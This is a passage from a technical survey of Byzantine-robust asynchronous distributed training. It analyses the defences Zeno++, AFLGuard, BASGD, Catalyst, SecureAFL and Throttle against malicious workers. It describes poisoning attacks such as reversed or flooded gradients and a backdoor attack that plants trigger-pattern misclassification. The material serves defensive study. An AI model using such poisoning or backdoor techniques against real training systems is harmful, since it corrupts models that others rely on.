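On the two-parameter loss (x² + y²)/2, far from the minimum, where ε hardly matters, a Byzantine gradient just passes if its cosine with the server's gradient is 0.02. The resulting step is almost perpendicular to the server's gradient and raises the loss by 0.6%. An honest gradient lowers the loss by 19%, so the attacker needs about 35 accepted updates to undo one honest update. An attacker who floods the server with gradients can supply that many. A larger ρ would stop the attack but reject more honest gradients.

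In a model with a million parameters, nearly all random vectors also pass when v is much shorter than 2.24, because they are almost exactly perpendicular to v. The flood of random vectors that Otsuka and colleagues tested would then add noise to training and make honest gradients staler.

### The convergence theorem

Xie and colleagues' convergence theorem for Zeno++ covers non-convex losses and bounds the average squared gradient over T accepted updates. If the server accepts one gradient in a hundred, it has to receive 100T gradients to make T updates, and the theorem puts no limit on how rarely the server accepts a gradient.

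The trusted data also have to resemble the training data, because the bound includes V₃, the largest expected squared distance between the trusted gradient and the true one. Another term grows with k², because an old v may point the wrong way. To make both terms vanish, Xie and colleagues set η = 1/(LT) and conclude that the average squared gradient shrinks like 1/(α√T), where α is a positive constant.

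However, α cannot stay constant as T grows. The theorem requires ρ to be at least α√η · V₁/V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are upper and lower limits on the squared length of the gradients. Suppose L, V₁ and V₂ are all 1, ε is 0.1, and T is 10,000. Then η is 0.0001 and ρ must be at least α/100. But a gradient identical to v passes the server's test only if ρ is at most 0.00011, so α can be no larger than 0.011, which makes 1/(α√T) about 0.9. For a million updates, α has to be ten times smaller, and 1/(α√T) is again about 0.9. If α stayed fixed as T grew, the server would eventually reject even perfect gradients. The theorem therefore does not show that Zeno++ converges, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

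### How Zeno++ performed

Zeno++ did much better in the CIFAR-10 tests in which Kardam failed. With no attack, it trained slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous SGD. When four of the ten workers sent gradients that were reversed and multiplied by ten, it was still just slightly slower than plain asynchronous SGD without an attack. With eight such workers, it slowed further but kept making progress, while plain asynchronous SGD failed.

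It also beat training on the server's 2,500 trusted photographs alone, even after Xie and colleagues tuned the step size for that baseline. This comparison matters because a server that could train a good model from its trusted data would not need the workers. But the trusted photographs were a random sample of the training set, so these tests don't show how well the method works with trusted data of a different kind.

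Zeno++ caught most of the Byzantine gradients but also rejected about half of the honest ones. With these settings, the smallest cosine it accepts is always below 0.02, so about half of the honest gradients must have been at least 89 degrees from v. Even with well-matched data, a typical honest gradient was almost perpendicular to the trusted one. Sampling noise probably explains much of this, since both gradients came from only 128 images. The test works because a slight tendency to point in the right direction adds up over thousands of updates, but it leaves little margin for error if the trusted data give v a different direction.

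### AFLGuard

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, object that honest gradients may not point the same way as v at all, because of delays and differences in data. Their server also computes v on trusted data, but it accepts an incoming gradient g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

and then uses g at its original length. The constant λ sets how far g may lie from v, relative to v's own length. They used 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset. With λ = 1.5, a gradient in the same direction as v may be up to 2.5 times as long, a perpendicular one up to 1.1 times, and a reversed one up to half as long. In the one-parameter example with v = 1, the server would accept anything from −0.5 to 2.5. That admits the honest 1 and 2 but not the older 4 and 8.

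Any λ above 1 lets some reversed gradients through. If honest workers send v and attackers send −(λ − 1)v, training stops once the attackers send 1/λ of all updates. This is 67% for λ = 1.5 and 56% for λ = 1.8. An attacker with only a few workers could reach either share by flooding the server with updates.

Fang and colleagues nevertheless state a guarantee for any number of malicious workers. It says that each update multiplies the limit on the model's distance from the best model by

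√(1 − 2ημL/(μ + L)) + ηLλ + 8ηΛ(λ + 1)

and then adds a small error, which is smaller for larger trusted datasets. As before, μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Λ depends on how well the trusted sample represents the gradient. The distance shrinks only if the multiplier is below 1. Its first term is never less than 1 − ηL, so the whole is at least 1 + ηL(λ − 1), and λ must be below 1. The guarantee therefore does not cover the values of λ used in the tests. In a test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, λ = 0.5 gave a high error rate because the server rejected many honest gradients.

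The last term causes another difficulty because Λ shrinks only with the square root of the number of trusted examples and grows with the number of parameters. Fang and colleagues tested a 100-parameter regression with 100 trusted examples, but the multiplier for that regression falls below 1 only with more than 100,000. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, an up-to-date v, and trusted data from the same distribution as the workers' data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet these assumptions, and rely on experiments for those networks.

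### Trusted data that do not match

The experiments used one synthetic and five real datasets, with 30 to 100 workers. By default, a fifth of the workers were malicious. The server held 100 trusted examples and recomputed v every ten updates. To make the trusted data unrepresentative, Fang and colleagues drew a chosen share of those examples from a single class. The table gives the error rates on MNIST, where a share of 10% matches the training data. The "adaptive" attack was tailored to AFLGuard.

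| Trusted examples from one class | Zeno++, no attack | AFLGuard, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive attack | AFLGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% | 88% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% | 90% | 12% |

Both methods worked under moderate mismatch, but Zeno++ failed at 80% mismatch even without an attack. AFLGuard still worked when every trusted image showed the same digit. Training on the trusted data alone gave an error rate of 21%, so the workers' gradients clearly improved AFLGuard's model.

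Its tolerance makes sense given the size of λ. A gradient perpendicular to v can pass if it is not too long, so even with poor trusted data the rule still limits the length of gradients. That is enough to stop several of the attacks, which used very long vectors such as reversed gradients multiplied by ten. Malicious workers also never exceeded 45% of the total, below the 67% at which short reversed gradients would stop training with λ = 1.5.

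AFLGuard did worse on a dataset of human movements recorded by smartphones when all the trusted examples came from one class. Its error rate was 12% without an attack and between 36% and 54% under attack.

Two choices in the experiments also favoured AFLGuard. First, Fang and colleagues chose λ using a separate validation set of 200 clean examples that did match the training data. A server with 200 such examples could use them as its trusted dataset, so the tests do not show that AFLGuard works without representative data. Second, their version of Zeno++ accepted a gradient only if its cosine with v was positive. Xie and colleagues' original settings are more lenient when v is short, so they might have rejected fewer honest gradients.

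Good trusted data do not stop every attack either. In a backdoor attack, malicious workers train on images marked with a small pattern and labelled with a class of the attacker's choice. The finished model works normally on other images but assigns marked ones to that class. The trusted images don't contain the pattern, so v carries no information about how a gradient affects marked images. On CIFAR-10, with trusted data that matched the training data, the backdoor worked on 95% of marked images under Zeno++ and on 1% under AFLGuard. The difference is probably because the attackers had lengthened their gradients to give them more influence. AFLGuard rejects long gradients, while Zeno++ shortens them and may then accept them. A backdoor gradient of ordinary length would be harder for AFLGuard to catch.

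### Sageflow

*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses server data differently. The server updates the model at fixed intervals and groups the workers' models by the version they started from. It runs each model on public data, discards those whose predictions are close to random guessing, and gives less weight to the remaining models with higher loss. The first check catches some corrupted models that the loss does not reveal early in training, and the second catches models trained on wrong labels.

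In a CIFAR-10 test where some workers were slow and a fifth of the participating workers were malicious and sent reversed, scaled-down models, Sageflow reached 64% accuracy. Zeno+ reached 9%, no better than guessing. But Sageflow is only partly asynchronous, because it collects updates for a set period before each step.

### Is it realistic to assume a trusted dataset?

Gao and colleagues argue that a server rarely has a separate trusted dataset, let alone one that closely matches the workers' data. One of them, Minghong Fang, is also the first author of AFLGuard, which calls it reasonable to assume such a dataset.

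Defenders of the assumption reply that the dataset can be small and a company can pay for it. Fang and colleagues give the example of Google, which trains its phone keyboard's word predictions by federated learning and could collect trusted examples from its employees. Park and colleagues point to public collections such as anonymised medical data. Xie and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or a group of trusted workers who upload some of their data with noise added to protect privacy.

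These replies are convincing for tasks such as recognising common objects, where anyone can collect and check a few hundred examples. They are weaker for data that users will not share, where federated learning is most useful. Employees may not type like the public, and uploading even noisy user data gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. Xie and colleagues did not test how such noise would affect their filter. The server's data must also be clean, and Fang and colleagues concede that AFLGuard may fail if an attacker has poisoned that data.

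Recent evidence suggests that differences among the workers' data are as much of a problem as the quality of the trusted data. Gao and colleagues tested Zeno++ and AFLGuard on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, while making the workers' data increasingly unequal. At the most extreme setting, 90% of each class went to a tenth of the workers. Both methods' error rates rose sharply when the data was highly unequal, even under fairly simple attacks.

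Gao and colleagues blame a growing mismatch between the trusted data and the workers' data. But they drew the 100 trusted images at random from all the workers' data combined, so the trusted dataset still represented the whole. However, it no longer resembled any one worker's data, and a server that judges each gradient separately has to compare it with one worker at a time. A more representative trusted dataset would probably not have helped. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, claim more broadly that variation in data and devices undermines existing asynchronous defences based on similarity between models.

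Unrepresentative server data causes problems in other settings too. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) studied a server that combines many workers' models at a time and holds data considerably different from theirs. Training on the server's data alone reached only about 22% accuracy. One version of the filter halved the number of updates the server used, which slowed training.

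Inspecting individual gradients also raises a privacy problem that better data would not solve. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that shows a server only the sum of many workers' updates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to combine with Sageflow, which must examine every model individually. Zeno++ and AFLGuard also need to see each gradient, although plain asynchronous SGD already reveals it by applying gradients one at a time. Privacy remains a concern even without trusted data. Gao and colleagues' defence estimates absent workers' updates from their past ones, and they admit that this may let the server infer more about each worker.

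## Can the server put together a set of gradients to compare?

A server without trusted data can judge a gradient only by comparing it with others, so it needs several at once. It can wait until enough arrive, or it can reuse the last gradient each worker sent. Yang and Li took the first approach with buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD), which they published in 2021 and extended in 2023 in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*.

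### Sorting workers into buffers

In BASGD the server keeps B buffers and assigns each worker to one of them by its number. With 15 workers, numbered 0 to 14, and five buffers, workers 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0, workers 1, 6 and 11 share buffer 1, and so on. Each time a gradient arrives, the server does the following:

1. It adds the gradient to the average in the sender's buffer.
2. If every buffer now holds at least one gradient, it applies a robust aggregator to the buffers' averages, updates the model and empties the buffers.
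3. It sends the newest model back to the worker, whether or not the model has changed, so the worker never waits.

Suppose the model has one parameter and honest gradients are close to 1. Worker 0 is Byzantine and sends −10. If workers 5 and 10 each send 1, the average in buffer 0 is −2.67. The other buffers average 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median of the five averages is 1.0. If worker 0 instead floods the server with 98 copies of −10, the average in buffer 0 falls to −9.78. The median is still 1.0 because all the copies go into buffer 0, which a single copy was enough to corrupt.

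A flood also doesn't trigger many extra steps, because the server can't update the model until the other four buffers have filled too, so the honest workers' delays stay about the same. Like any limit on individual workers, this protection fails if an attacker can pose as several workers.

The median of five averages tolerates two spoiled buffers. If a second attacker drags one of the averages of 1.0 down to −9.78, the median becomes 0.9, which is still an honest value. With a third spoiled buffer, the median is −9.78. Three attackers therefore control the median if each is in a different buffer, which would happen 59% of the time if they were placed at random. Even six attackers would do little harm if they filled buffers 0 and 1, but the guarantee has to hold for every placement, so it can cover only two attackers among the 15 workers. An ordinary synchronous median of 15 gradients would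 tolerate seven.

### How many buffers?

With more buffers, the server can tolerate more attackers, but the buffers take longer to fill. The table shows the trade-off for 30 workers of equal speed. If the workers take turns, B gradients fill B buffers. If they report in random order, the server waits for the last few empty buffers to fill while other gradients go to buffers that are already full.

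| Buffers | Spoiled buffers the median survives | Gradients per step, workers taking turns | Gradients per step, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| 15 | 7 | 15 | 50 |
| 30 | 14 | 30 | 120 |

The extra gradients still have some use, because averaging them reduces the noise in each buffer. Updating the model less often also makes gradients less stale. When 15 workers take turns in plain asynchronous SGD, every gradient is 15 updates late. With five buffers, the model changes only once every five gradients, so the delay is three updates.

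Yang and Li advise setting B according to the largest share of Byzantine workers the system should tolerate. To survive f attackers in f different buffers, the median needs at least 2f + 1 buffers. As with ByzSGD's quorum, B also can't exceed n − f, because the attackers may stay silent, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With 15 workers, the server could tolerate up to four attackers, using nine to 11 buffers.

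### When a whole buffer goes quiet

If all the workers assigned to one buffer are slow or offline, the server can't take a step however many gradients the others send. In BASGD, if the server has not updated the model for a set number of seconds, it therefore empties all the buffers and divides the recently responsive workers evenly among them. The server doesn't need to notify the workers of the change, because only the server uses the assignments.

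Suppose that 12 of the 15 workers take 2 seconds per gradient, and the other three take a minute and share buffer 0. Without a timer, the first step would take a minute, as in synchronous SGD. With a ten-second timer, the server waits ten seconds, then discards the gradients it has collected and reassigns the workers so that every buffer has at least two fast ones. From then on it can take a step about every two seconds.

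A timer that is too short empties the buffers before they can fill. Yang and Li tested different timer lengths with ten buffers and three extra workers that took ten times as long as the rest. At 0.01 seconds the server hardly ever updated the model, and at 100 seconds it was too slow to deal with blocked buffers. Timers from 0.1 to 10 seconds worked well, so the setting doesn't need to be precise.

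Reassignment can also help attackers. Three Byzantine workers that shared one buffer may be in three different buffers afterwards, and three of five buffers are enough to control the median. The convergence proofs allow for the worst arrangement, but their limit on Byzantine workers also includes very late ones. With five buffers that limit is two, so one attacker and two honest stragglers would exceed it.

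### What momentum adds

BASGDm, the later version, differs only in that workers send momentum vectors instead of gradients. As in synchronous training, momentum averages out the noise in honest workers' gradients and makes small, persistent attacks easier to detect.

The first theorem for BASGD without momentum leaves a permanent error proportional to the number of parameters. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the length of the true gradient. For a network with a million parameters, the remaining error is much larger than that limit already allows, unless the noise is about a million times smaller than the gradients. A more useful theorem shows that if an aggregator brings synchronous training to within a certain error, BASGD with the same aggregator gets about as close, given enough steps. Buffering is therefore a general way to adapt synchronous defences for asynchronous use.

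With momentum, shared data and a suitable aggregator, the average squared gradient goes to zero like 1/√T after T steps. But the longest delay, τmax, affects the slowest-shrinking part of the bound, whereas in plain asynchronous SGD without attackers it affects only a part that shrinks faster, like 1/T. When the delay dominates, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows like (τmax + 1)², with delays counted from zero, so a longest delay of ten updates could require 121 times as many steps as no delay. Yang and Li suggest that delay gives attackers more opportunity, but they don't know whether this strong dependence is real or a weakness of the proof. When workers hold different data, a constant error remains even with momentum, and they call removing it an open problem.

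### How BASGD performed

The main tests used the same 30-worker CIFAR-10 set-up as the retest of Kardam, with random delays. Without an attack, plain asynchronous SGD was the most accurate. BASGD was slightly less accurate, and its accuracy fell further as the number of buffers rose from five to 30.

BASGDm added little computing time. Plain asynchronous SGD took 1,172 seconds for 160 passes through the data. BASGDm with ten buffers took 1,191 seconds with the trimmed mean (2% more) and just under 1,290 with the geometric median or centred clipping (10% more). Each method processed the same amount of data, but they did not necessarily reach the same accuracy.

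Yang and Li then tested BASGD with three Byzantine workers and ten buffers, and with six Byzantine workers and 15 buffers. BASGD trained well when attackers added random noise or sent the reversed, tenfold gradients that defeated Kardam. Momentum made a considerable difference against the subtler attacks, "Fall of Empires" and "A Little Is Enough", except when "A Little Is Enough" had only three attackers and was too weak to show a difference between the methods. To run these attacks without simultaneous gradients, Yang and Li let the attackers see the last vector that each honest worker had sent.

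On a language-modelling task with three attackers and 15 buffers, BASGD with the trimmed mean did slightly worse than Kardam under both subtle attacks. BASGDm did better than Kardam with every aggregator tested. None of the experiments included flooding, so the evidence for protection against it comes only from the design of the buffers.

### Does BASGD still count as asynchronous?

The workers remain asynchronous, since they never wait for one another. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* describes its server as semi-asynchronous, because the server doesn't update the model until all the buffers have filled. Yang and Li defend this restriction by citing the impossibility theorem.

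Gao and colleagues nevertheless class BASGD as fully asynchronous, grouping it with methods that update the model after every message. They use "semi-asynchronous" for methods that wait for a batch of late updates, a definition that also fits BASGD.

How much this slows training depends on how the workers are divided into buffers. In the earlier example with workers A, B and C, a median that tolerates one attacker needs three buffers, so each worker has its own. The server then has to wait for C before every step and takes ten steps in 90 seconds, as many as a synchronous server. It uses 73 gradients instead of 30, though, because A and B keep working while C finishes. The gain over a synchronous server is larger with many workers per buffer, because the server waits only for the fastest active worker in each one. BASGD therefore suits large groups whose slow workers are spread across the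 buffers, but helps small groups little.

### Reusing each worker's last message

In Dahan and Levy's method, the server aggregates every worker's latest message each time a new one arrives, so it never has to wait. They call the method asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, after the optimiser it builds on.

The server also counts how many updates each worker has sent since training began and uses these counts as weights. To find the weighted median of a set of numbers, it sorts them, adds up their weights from the smallest number upwards, and takes the number at which the running total first passes half of the total weight. For vectors, it does this separately for each parameter. There is also a weighted geometric median, which multiplies each distance by the worker's count.

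The weights make sense because a message from a busy worker contains more information. In this method, each message draws on all the gradients the worker has computed so far, so noise with variance σ² per gradient falls to roughly σ²/10 after ten updates. If three honest workers have sent 10, 20 and 30 updates, the plain average of their messages has a variance of σ²/49, while the weighted average has a variance of σ²/60. With 1, 1 and 98 updates, the gap is much larger, at σ²/4.5 against σ²/100.

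Weighting also lets an attacker gain votes by reporting often. Suppose the three honest workers, with 10, 20 and 30 updates, send gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker sends −10.

| Attacker's updates | Attacker's share of the weight | Weighted median | Ordinary median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 45% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 54% | −10 | 0.95 |

With 70 updates, one worker out of four controls the result. The ordinary median doesn't use the counts, so it would be safe in all three cases, although the attacker's messages would still trigger extra steps. The counts never reset, so the attacker keeps its majority until the honest workers have sent more updates than it has.

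Weighting helps in the opposite case, when the attackers are slow but outnumber the honest workers. If one honest worker has sent 60 updates and two Byzantine workers have sent ten each, the attackers control the ordinary median, but the honest worker determines the weighted median. Weighting therefore protects against many slow attackers but makes fast ones more dangerous. This fits Dahan and Levy's assumption that fewer than half of all updates are Byzantine.

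### Trimming the stored messages

Like the ordinary median, a weighted median can miss the average even when every worker is honest. Dahan and Levy therefore use it only as a reference point:

1. The server computes the weighted median or weighted geometric median.
2. It sorts the messages by their distance from that point.
3. It keeps the nearest ones until they hold a share 1 − λ of the total weight, where λ is the largest Byzantine share it should tolerate. If the last message would exceed this share, the server reduces that message's weight to fit.
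4. It takes the weighted average of the messages it has kept.

When the attacker has sent 50 updates, λ must be at least 5/11. At 5/11, the server keeps 60 of the 110 units of weight. The three honest messages are nearest to the median of 0.9 and fill those 60 units, so the result is exactly their weighted average, 1.03. If λ is 0, the server keeps all the weight, and the method becomes ordinary weighted averaging.

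The proven benefit is much smaller than this example suggests. Dahan and Levy prove that trimming changes the aggregator's constant from c to at most 60λ(1 + c). Since c is about 1 when attackers are rare, this helps only if fewer than about 0.8% of updates are Byzantine. But trimming sometimes improved accuracy in their tests with Byzantine shares between 10% and 40%, so the factor of 60 is probably far too pessimistic.

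### Making old messages comparable again

The μ²-SGD optimiser uses two kinds of averaging, which Dahan and Levy call double momentum, to reduce the spread that delay causes among stored messages.

The first makes the model sent to the workers change more slowly. The server updates its parameters w as usual, but it sends the workers x, a running average of all the values of w so far. The value at update t has weight t, so recent values count more. Even so, after 10,000 updates the newest value makes up only 0.02% of the average, and x barely moves from one update to the next.

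If D is the greatest distance between any two models that training allows, two averages τ updates apart can differ by at most 4Dτ/t. With D = 1, averages 20 updates apart are within 0.8 of each other after 100 updates, 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.008 after 10,000. With the earlier values of σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound on the squared difference between two honest gradients is 33 times its value for simultaneous gradients after 100 updates and 1.3 times after 1,000. After 10,000 it is almost exactly the same, so a message that is 20 updates old is nearly as good as a new one.

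The second kind of averaging happens on the workers. Ordinary momentum mixes in gradients from old models, which makes it stale. In μ²-SGD, a worker that has received a new model computes two gradients on the same fresh data, one at the new model and one at the last model it used. It then sends

d_new = g(x_new) + (1 − 1/s) · (d_old − g(x_old))

where d_old is its previous message and s is the number of updates it has made. The difference between the two gradients shows how far the slope has changed between the two models, and the formula uses that change to bring the old message up to date.

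Suppose the loss is x²/2, there is no noise, and a worker that sent 8 when the model was at 8 now receives a model at 1. The old message and the old gradient cancel, so the worker sends exactly 1. With ordinary momentum that gives the past a weight of 0.9, it would send 7.3. When there is noise, the factor 1/s gives every past gradient the same weight, so after 100 of the worker's own updates, the noise in its message is about a tenth of the noise in a single gradient.

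The worker's correction brings its message up to date only for the model it has just received. The message then becomes outdated on the server until the worker sends a new one, though the slow-moving average limits the damage. Each update also requires a second gradient computation, which roughly doubles the workers' load.

### The convergence rate

Dahan and Levy bound the gap between the loss after T updates and the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants, the bound is

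(G·D + L·D²·τ̄·√(1 + c)) / T + D·s̃·√(1 + c·n) / √T

Here G is the length of the gradient at the best model, τ̄ is the longest delay at each moment, averaged over training, n is the number of workers, and c is the aggregator's constant. The quantity s̃² combines sampling noise with the effect of irregular delays.

In the long run, attackers slow training through the factor √(1 + c·n) in the error bound, which means that training takes 1 + c·n times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. A weighted median on its own has c = 1 even when every worker is honest, so with 25 workers the bound requires 26 times as many updates. With trimming and λ = 0, c can be zero, which removes the penalty. Dahan and Levy's method was the first asynchronous Byzantine method with a proven error bound that both goes to zero and matches the best possible rate when nobody attacks. Unlike the bound in the first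 BASGD theorem, theirs doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

It requires several assumptions. The loss must be convex, and the model must stay within a bounded region. All honest workers must draw on the same data, and a gradient's delay must not depend on the data used to compute it. Byzantine workers must send fewer than half of the updates at every point in training. Each worker's delay may vary by at most a factor K, and part of s̃² grows like K². If an attacker alternates between silence and flooding and makes an honest worker's delay swing between 20 and 200 updates, K is 10 and that part becomes 100 times as large as with a constant delay.

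Convexity is the hardest of these to do without, because the method evaluates gradients at an average of past models. On a convex loss, the average of two good models is at least as good as the worse of the two. A neural network's loss can have separate minima with higher loss between them. If the minima are at −1 and 1, for example, their average is 0, where the loss can be higher than at either minimum.

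### What the tests of μ²-SGD measured

Dahan and Levy trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared weighted and unweighted aggregators using 17 workers, some of which reported much more often than others. Weighting consistently improved accuracy. However, eight of the workers (47%) were Byzantine but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, so the weighted aggregators faced a smaller share of bad inputs. Other tests on MNIST included one very fast Byzantine worker among nine, the case in which weighting should do worst. Those tests compared weighted aggregators with and without trimming, and different optimisers, but not weighted with unweighted aggregators.

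Double momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both usually beat plain SGD. However, the tests did not use the settings from the theory, where the average covers all past models and so changes more and more slowly as training goes on. They gave the newest model a fixed weight of 10%, so the average covered roughly the last ten models and did not keep slowing down. The workers' averages likewise gave the newest gradient a fixed weight of 25%. The tests therefore confirm that using history helps, but they don't test the mechanism that makes old messages comparable in the proof.

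### Catalyst: comparing late updates with others of the same age

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Catalyst, which compares only updates that started from the same model. The server waits until 2f + 1 different clients (federated learning's usual term for workers) have sent updates computed from the newest model. It then groups the updates by direction, keeps the largest group, shortens unusually long updates and averages the rest.

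Clients that have not reported by then can still contribute. The server keeps the updates for the last few versions of the model (five in the tests). When a late update arrives, the server immediately sends the client the newest model. Before the next step, it compares the late update with the earlier updates for the same version, and uses it if it belongs to the largest group. Honest updates therefore never look suspicious merely because they are old. The older a late update is, the less it counts, and the effect of late updates also depends on how many clients sent them. The published formula subtracts the late clients' progress from the model instead of adding it, but this is presumably a misprint, since it would undo their training.

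Catalyst's server accepts only one update per client for each version of the model, so a client gains nothing by flooding it. But a fast client that has already sent an update for the newest model has to wait for the next version, which neither BASGD nor μ²-SGD requires. Cox and colleagues say that 2f + 1 clients are enough, but acknowledge that Catalyst is then synchronous. If Byzantine clients can stay silent, Catalyst needs at least 3f + 1 clients, or the server might never collect enough updates.

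In a test on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, ten of them faulty, Catalyst reached 69% accuracy and BASGD 39% when the attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. On MNIST, the figures were 92% and 82%. Without an attack, Catalyst reached 65% on CIFAR-10 and BASGD 43%.

Oddly, BASGD did worse without attackers than when attackers sent random updates, where it reached 56%. The settings probably explain this. Cox and colleagues gave BASGD 2f + 1 buffers, where f is the number of attackers, so it had 21 buffers with ten attackers but only one with none. With one buffer, BASGD is plain asynchronous SGD, which applies each noisy gradient by itself. All methods used the same step size, which may have been too large for single gradients. The result without an attack is therefore weak evidence about buffering. The clients' computing times also varied by only about 20% around their average,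 so the test does not show how well Catalyst works with very slow clients.

### SecureAFL: estimating what absent clients would send

SecureAFL, which Gao and colleagues published in April 2026, has the server estimate the missing updates. When one client's update arrives, the server applies the L-BFGS correction to the last update from each of the other n − 1 clients to estimate what they would send if they had the current model. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of the real update and the estimates.

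Before doing so, SecureAFL checks the real update with a smoothness filter. Like Kardam, it divides a change in gradient by a change in model, but it uses the client's own last two updates and the two models the client computed them on. This removes the mismatch that made Kardam reject honest late gradients. With the loss x²/2, a client that sends 8 at x = 8 and later 1 at x = 1 has a ratio of 1, however many updates the server made in between. The server accepts the update if its ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios recorded so far. Otherwise, the server takes a step using the estimates alone.

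All three parts matter, as tests on clothing images with a fifth of the clients malicious show. The table gives the error rates.

| Version | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full SecureAFL | 12% | 18% |
| Average instead of median | 12% | 35% |
| No filter | 16% | 90% |
| No estimates | 17% | 90% |
| Estimates only, ignoring the arriving update | 41% | 63% |

The filter has a weakness that these tests may not have exposed. The server records every ratio, including those of the updates it rejects. Attackers who send more than a fifth of all updates can therefore raise the threshold as high as they like by sending wildly different vectors each time, which adds huge ratios to the record. Only the median would then protect the model. Since the record has no limit per client, a single client could raise the threshold this way by flooding the server with updates.

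Every message also triggers a step, even if the server rejects it. With perfect estimates this would do little harm, because the estimated gradients would shrink to zero as the model approached the minimum. In the earlier one-parameter example, a flood of rejected messages would bring the model to 0 and leave it there, whereas uncorrected stored gradients carried it past 0 to −2. But the real estimates contained large errors, and the model trains poorly on estimates alone (last row of the table). A flood would push SecureAFL towards training that way, since most steps would use no new honest gradient.

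The convergence proof assumes that the estimation error stays below a fixed bound, so it doesn't establish that the server can put together a reliable set of gradients to compare. The proof also leaves a permanent error that depends on that bound, sampling noise, delay and the differences between clients' data.

SecureAFL needs more memory than the other methods in return. For 50 clients and a model with 140,000 parameters, Gao and colleagues report that the server used 0.456 gigabytes of memory and took 0.03 seconds per update instead of 0.02. To estimate curvature, the server stores three vectors per client, each as long as the model. These take up little memory for small networks, but with 50 clients and a billion parameters at four bytes each, the vectors alone would take up 600 gigabytes.

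## Can each worker's influence be capped instead?

A server can also limit how far any one worker can move the model, without judging the worker's gradients. Two methods published in 2026 do this without trusted data or buffers. Throttle limits the total weight of each worker's updates, while FAR-SIGN makes every update the same size.

### How Throttle weights each report

Otsuka and colleagues published Throttle in September 2026. It divides training into rounds. Within a round, the server applies every gradient on arrival, as in asynchronous SGD, but multiplies the step size by a weight. A worker's first gradient in the round has weight 1/n, and its later ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is a constant greater than 1. However many gradients a worker sends, its total weight stays below

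1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The server also clips each repeat gradient to a maximum length, since a small weight would not contain an enormous vector.

The round ends once all n workers have reported at least once. The server then sends every worker the current model, discards any gradients still in progress and resets the weights. Otsuka and colleagues call this a hard restart.

With q = 2, a round of the three-worker example goes as follows.

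| Time | Worker reporting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A | 1/3 |
| 4 s | A | 1/2 |
| 5 s | B | 1/3 |
| 6 s | A | 1/4 |
| 8 s | A | 1/8 |
| 9 s | C | 1/3 (round ends) |

A's weights add up to 1.21, and their sum would stay below 1.34 even if A sent a million gradients. The restart throws away four seconds of B's work and one second of A's. Over 90 seconds the server uses 60 gradients, compared with 73 in plain asynchronous SGD and 30 in synchronous SGD.

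A worker's first gradient can count for much less than its second. With 25 workers and q = 1.1, the weights are 0.04 and 0.91, because the 25 first gradients together make up one ordinary synchronous step, whereas each repeat is an additional step that uses only one worker's gradient. A worker's repeats can total up to ten full steps at q = 1.1 and two at q = 1.5, the two values that Otsuka and colleagues tested, but only a tenth of a step at q = 11. Throttle therefore approaches synchronous SGD as q grows, and something close to asynchronous SGD as q falls towards 1.

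Unlike Dahan and Levy's method, Throttle needs no limit on the Byzantine share of updates, but it does need a fixed list of workers.

### Aggregating gradients one at a time

After each restart, the server receives n gradients of the same model, one from each worker, which plain asynchronous SGD never provides. They still arrive separately, and the server has to use each one immediately. It therefore needs a robust aggregator that it can split into a separate adjustment A for each gradient:

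result = (A(g₁) + A(g₂) + … + A(gₙ)) / n

A single pass of centred clipping has this form. Otsuka and colleagues call its starting estimate the anchor. In the earlier example, with an anchor of 0.8 and a radius of 0.5, the four honest gradients stay as they are and the attacker's −10 becomes 0.3. The server can clip each gradient as it arrives and apply a fifth of the result. By the end of the round it has applied 0.86 in total, the same as if it had waited for all five. When Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centred clipping, they noted that it was compatible with asynchronous updates.

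The server must know the anchor before the first gradient arrives. Throttle uses zero as the anchor in the first round and the previous round's aggregated result after that. Otsuka and colleagues prove that some side information of this kind is necessary. Suppose A depended only on the gradient. If every worker is honest and sends the same vector, a robust aggregator must return that vector, so A must leave every vector unchanged. The result is then the plain average. If four honest workers send 1 and an attacker sends 6, the average is 2, even though the honest workers all agree.

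They also propose a stricter alternative, the centred truncated mean, which replaces any gradient outside the radius with the anchor. In the example, the attacker's −10 becomes 0.8, and the result improves to 0.96. An attacker who knows the radius can send 0.31 instead, which brings the result back to 0.86. The rule's squared error is proven to be at most 10δV², where δ is the Byzantine fraction of workers and V² bounds the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and the anchor. A server that used only the anchor would have an error of at most V², so the rule's limit is lower only if fewer than 10% of workers are Byzantine.

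Either rule works well only if the anchor is close to the current honest average. Repeats may have moved the model a long way since the previous round's first gradients, and a radius wide enough to allow for this also lets attackers' gradients through. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of a radius of 2G, where G is the greatest length of an honest gradient. That radius leaves all honest gradients intact, but also any Byzantine gradient of length G, whatever its direction.

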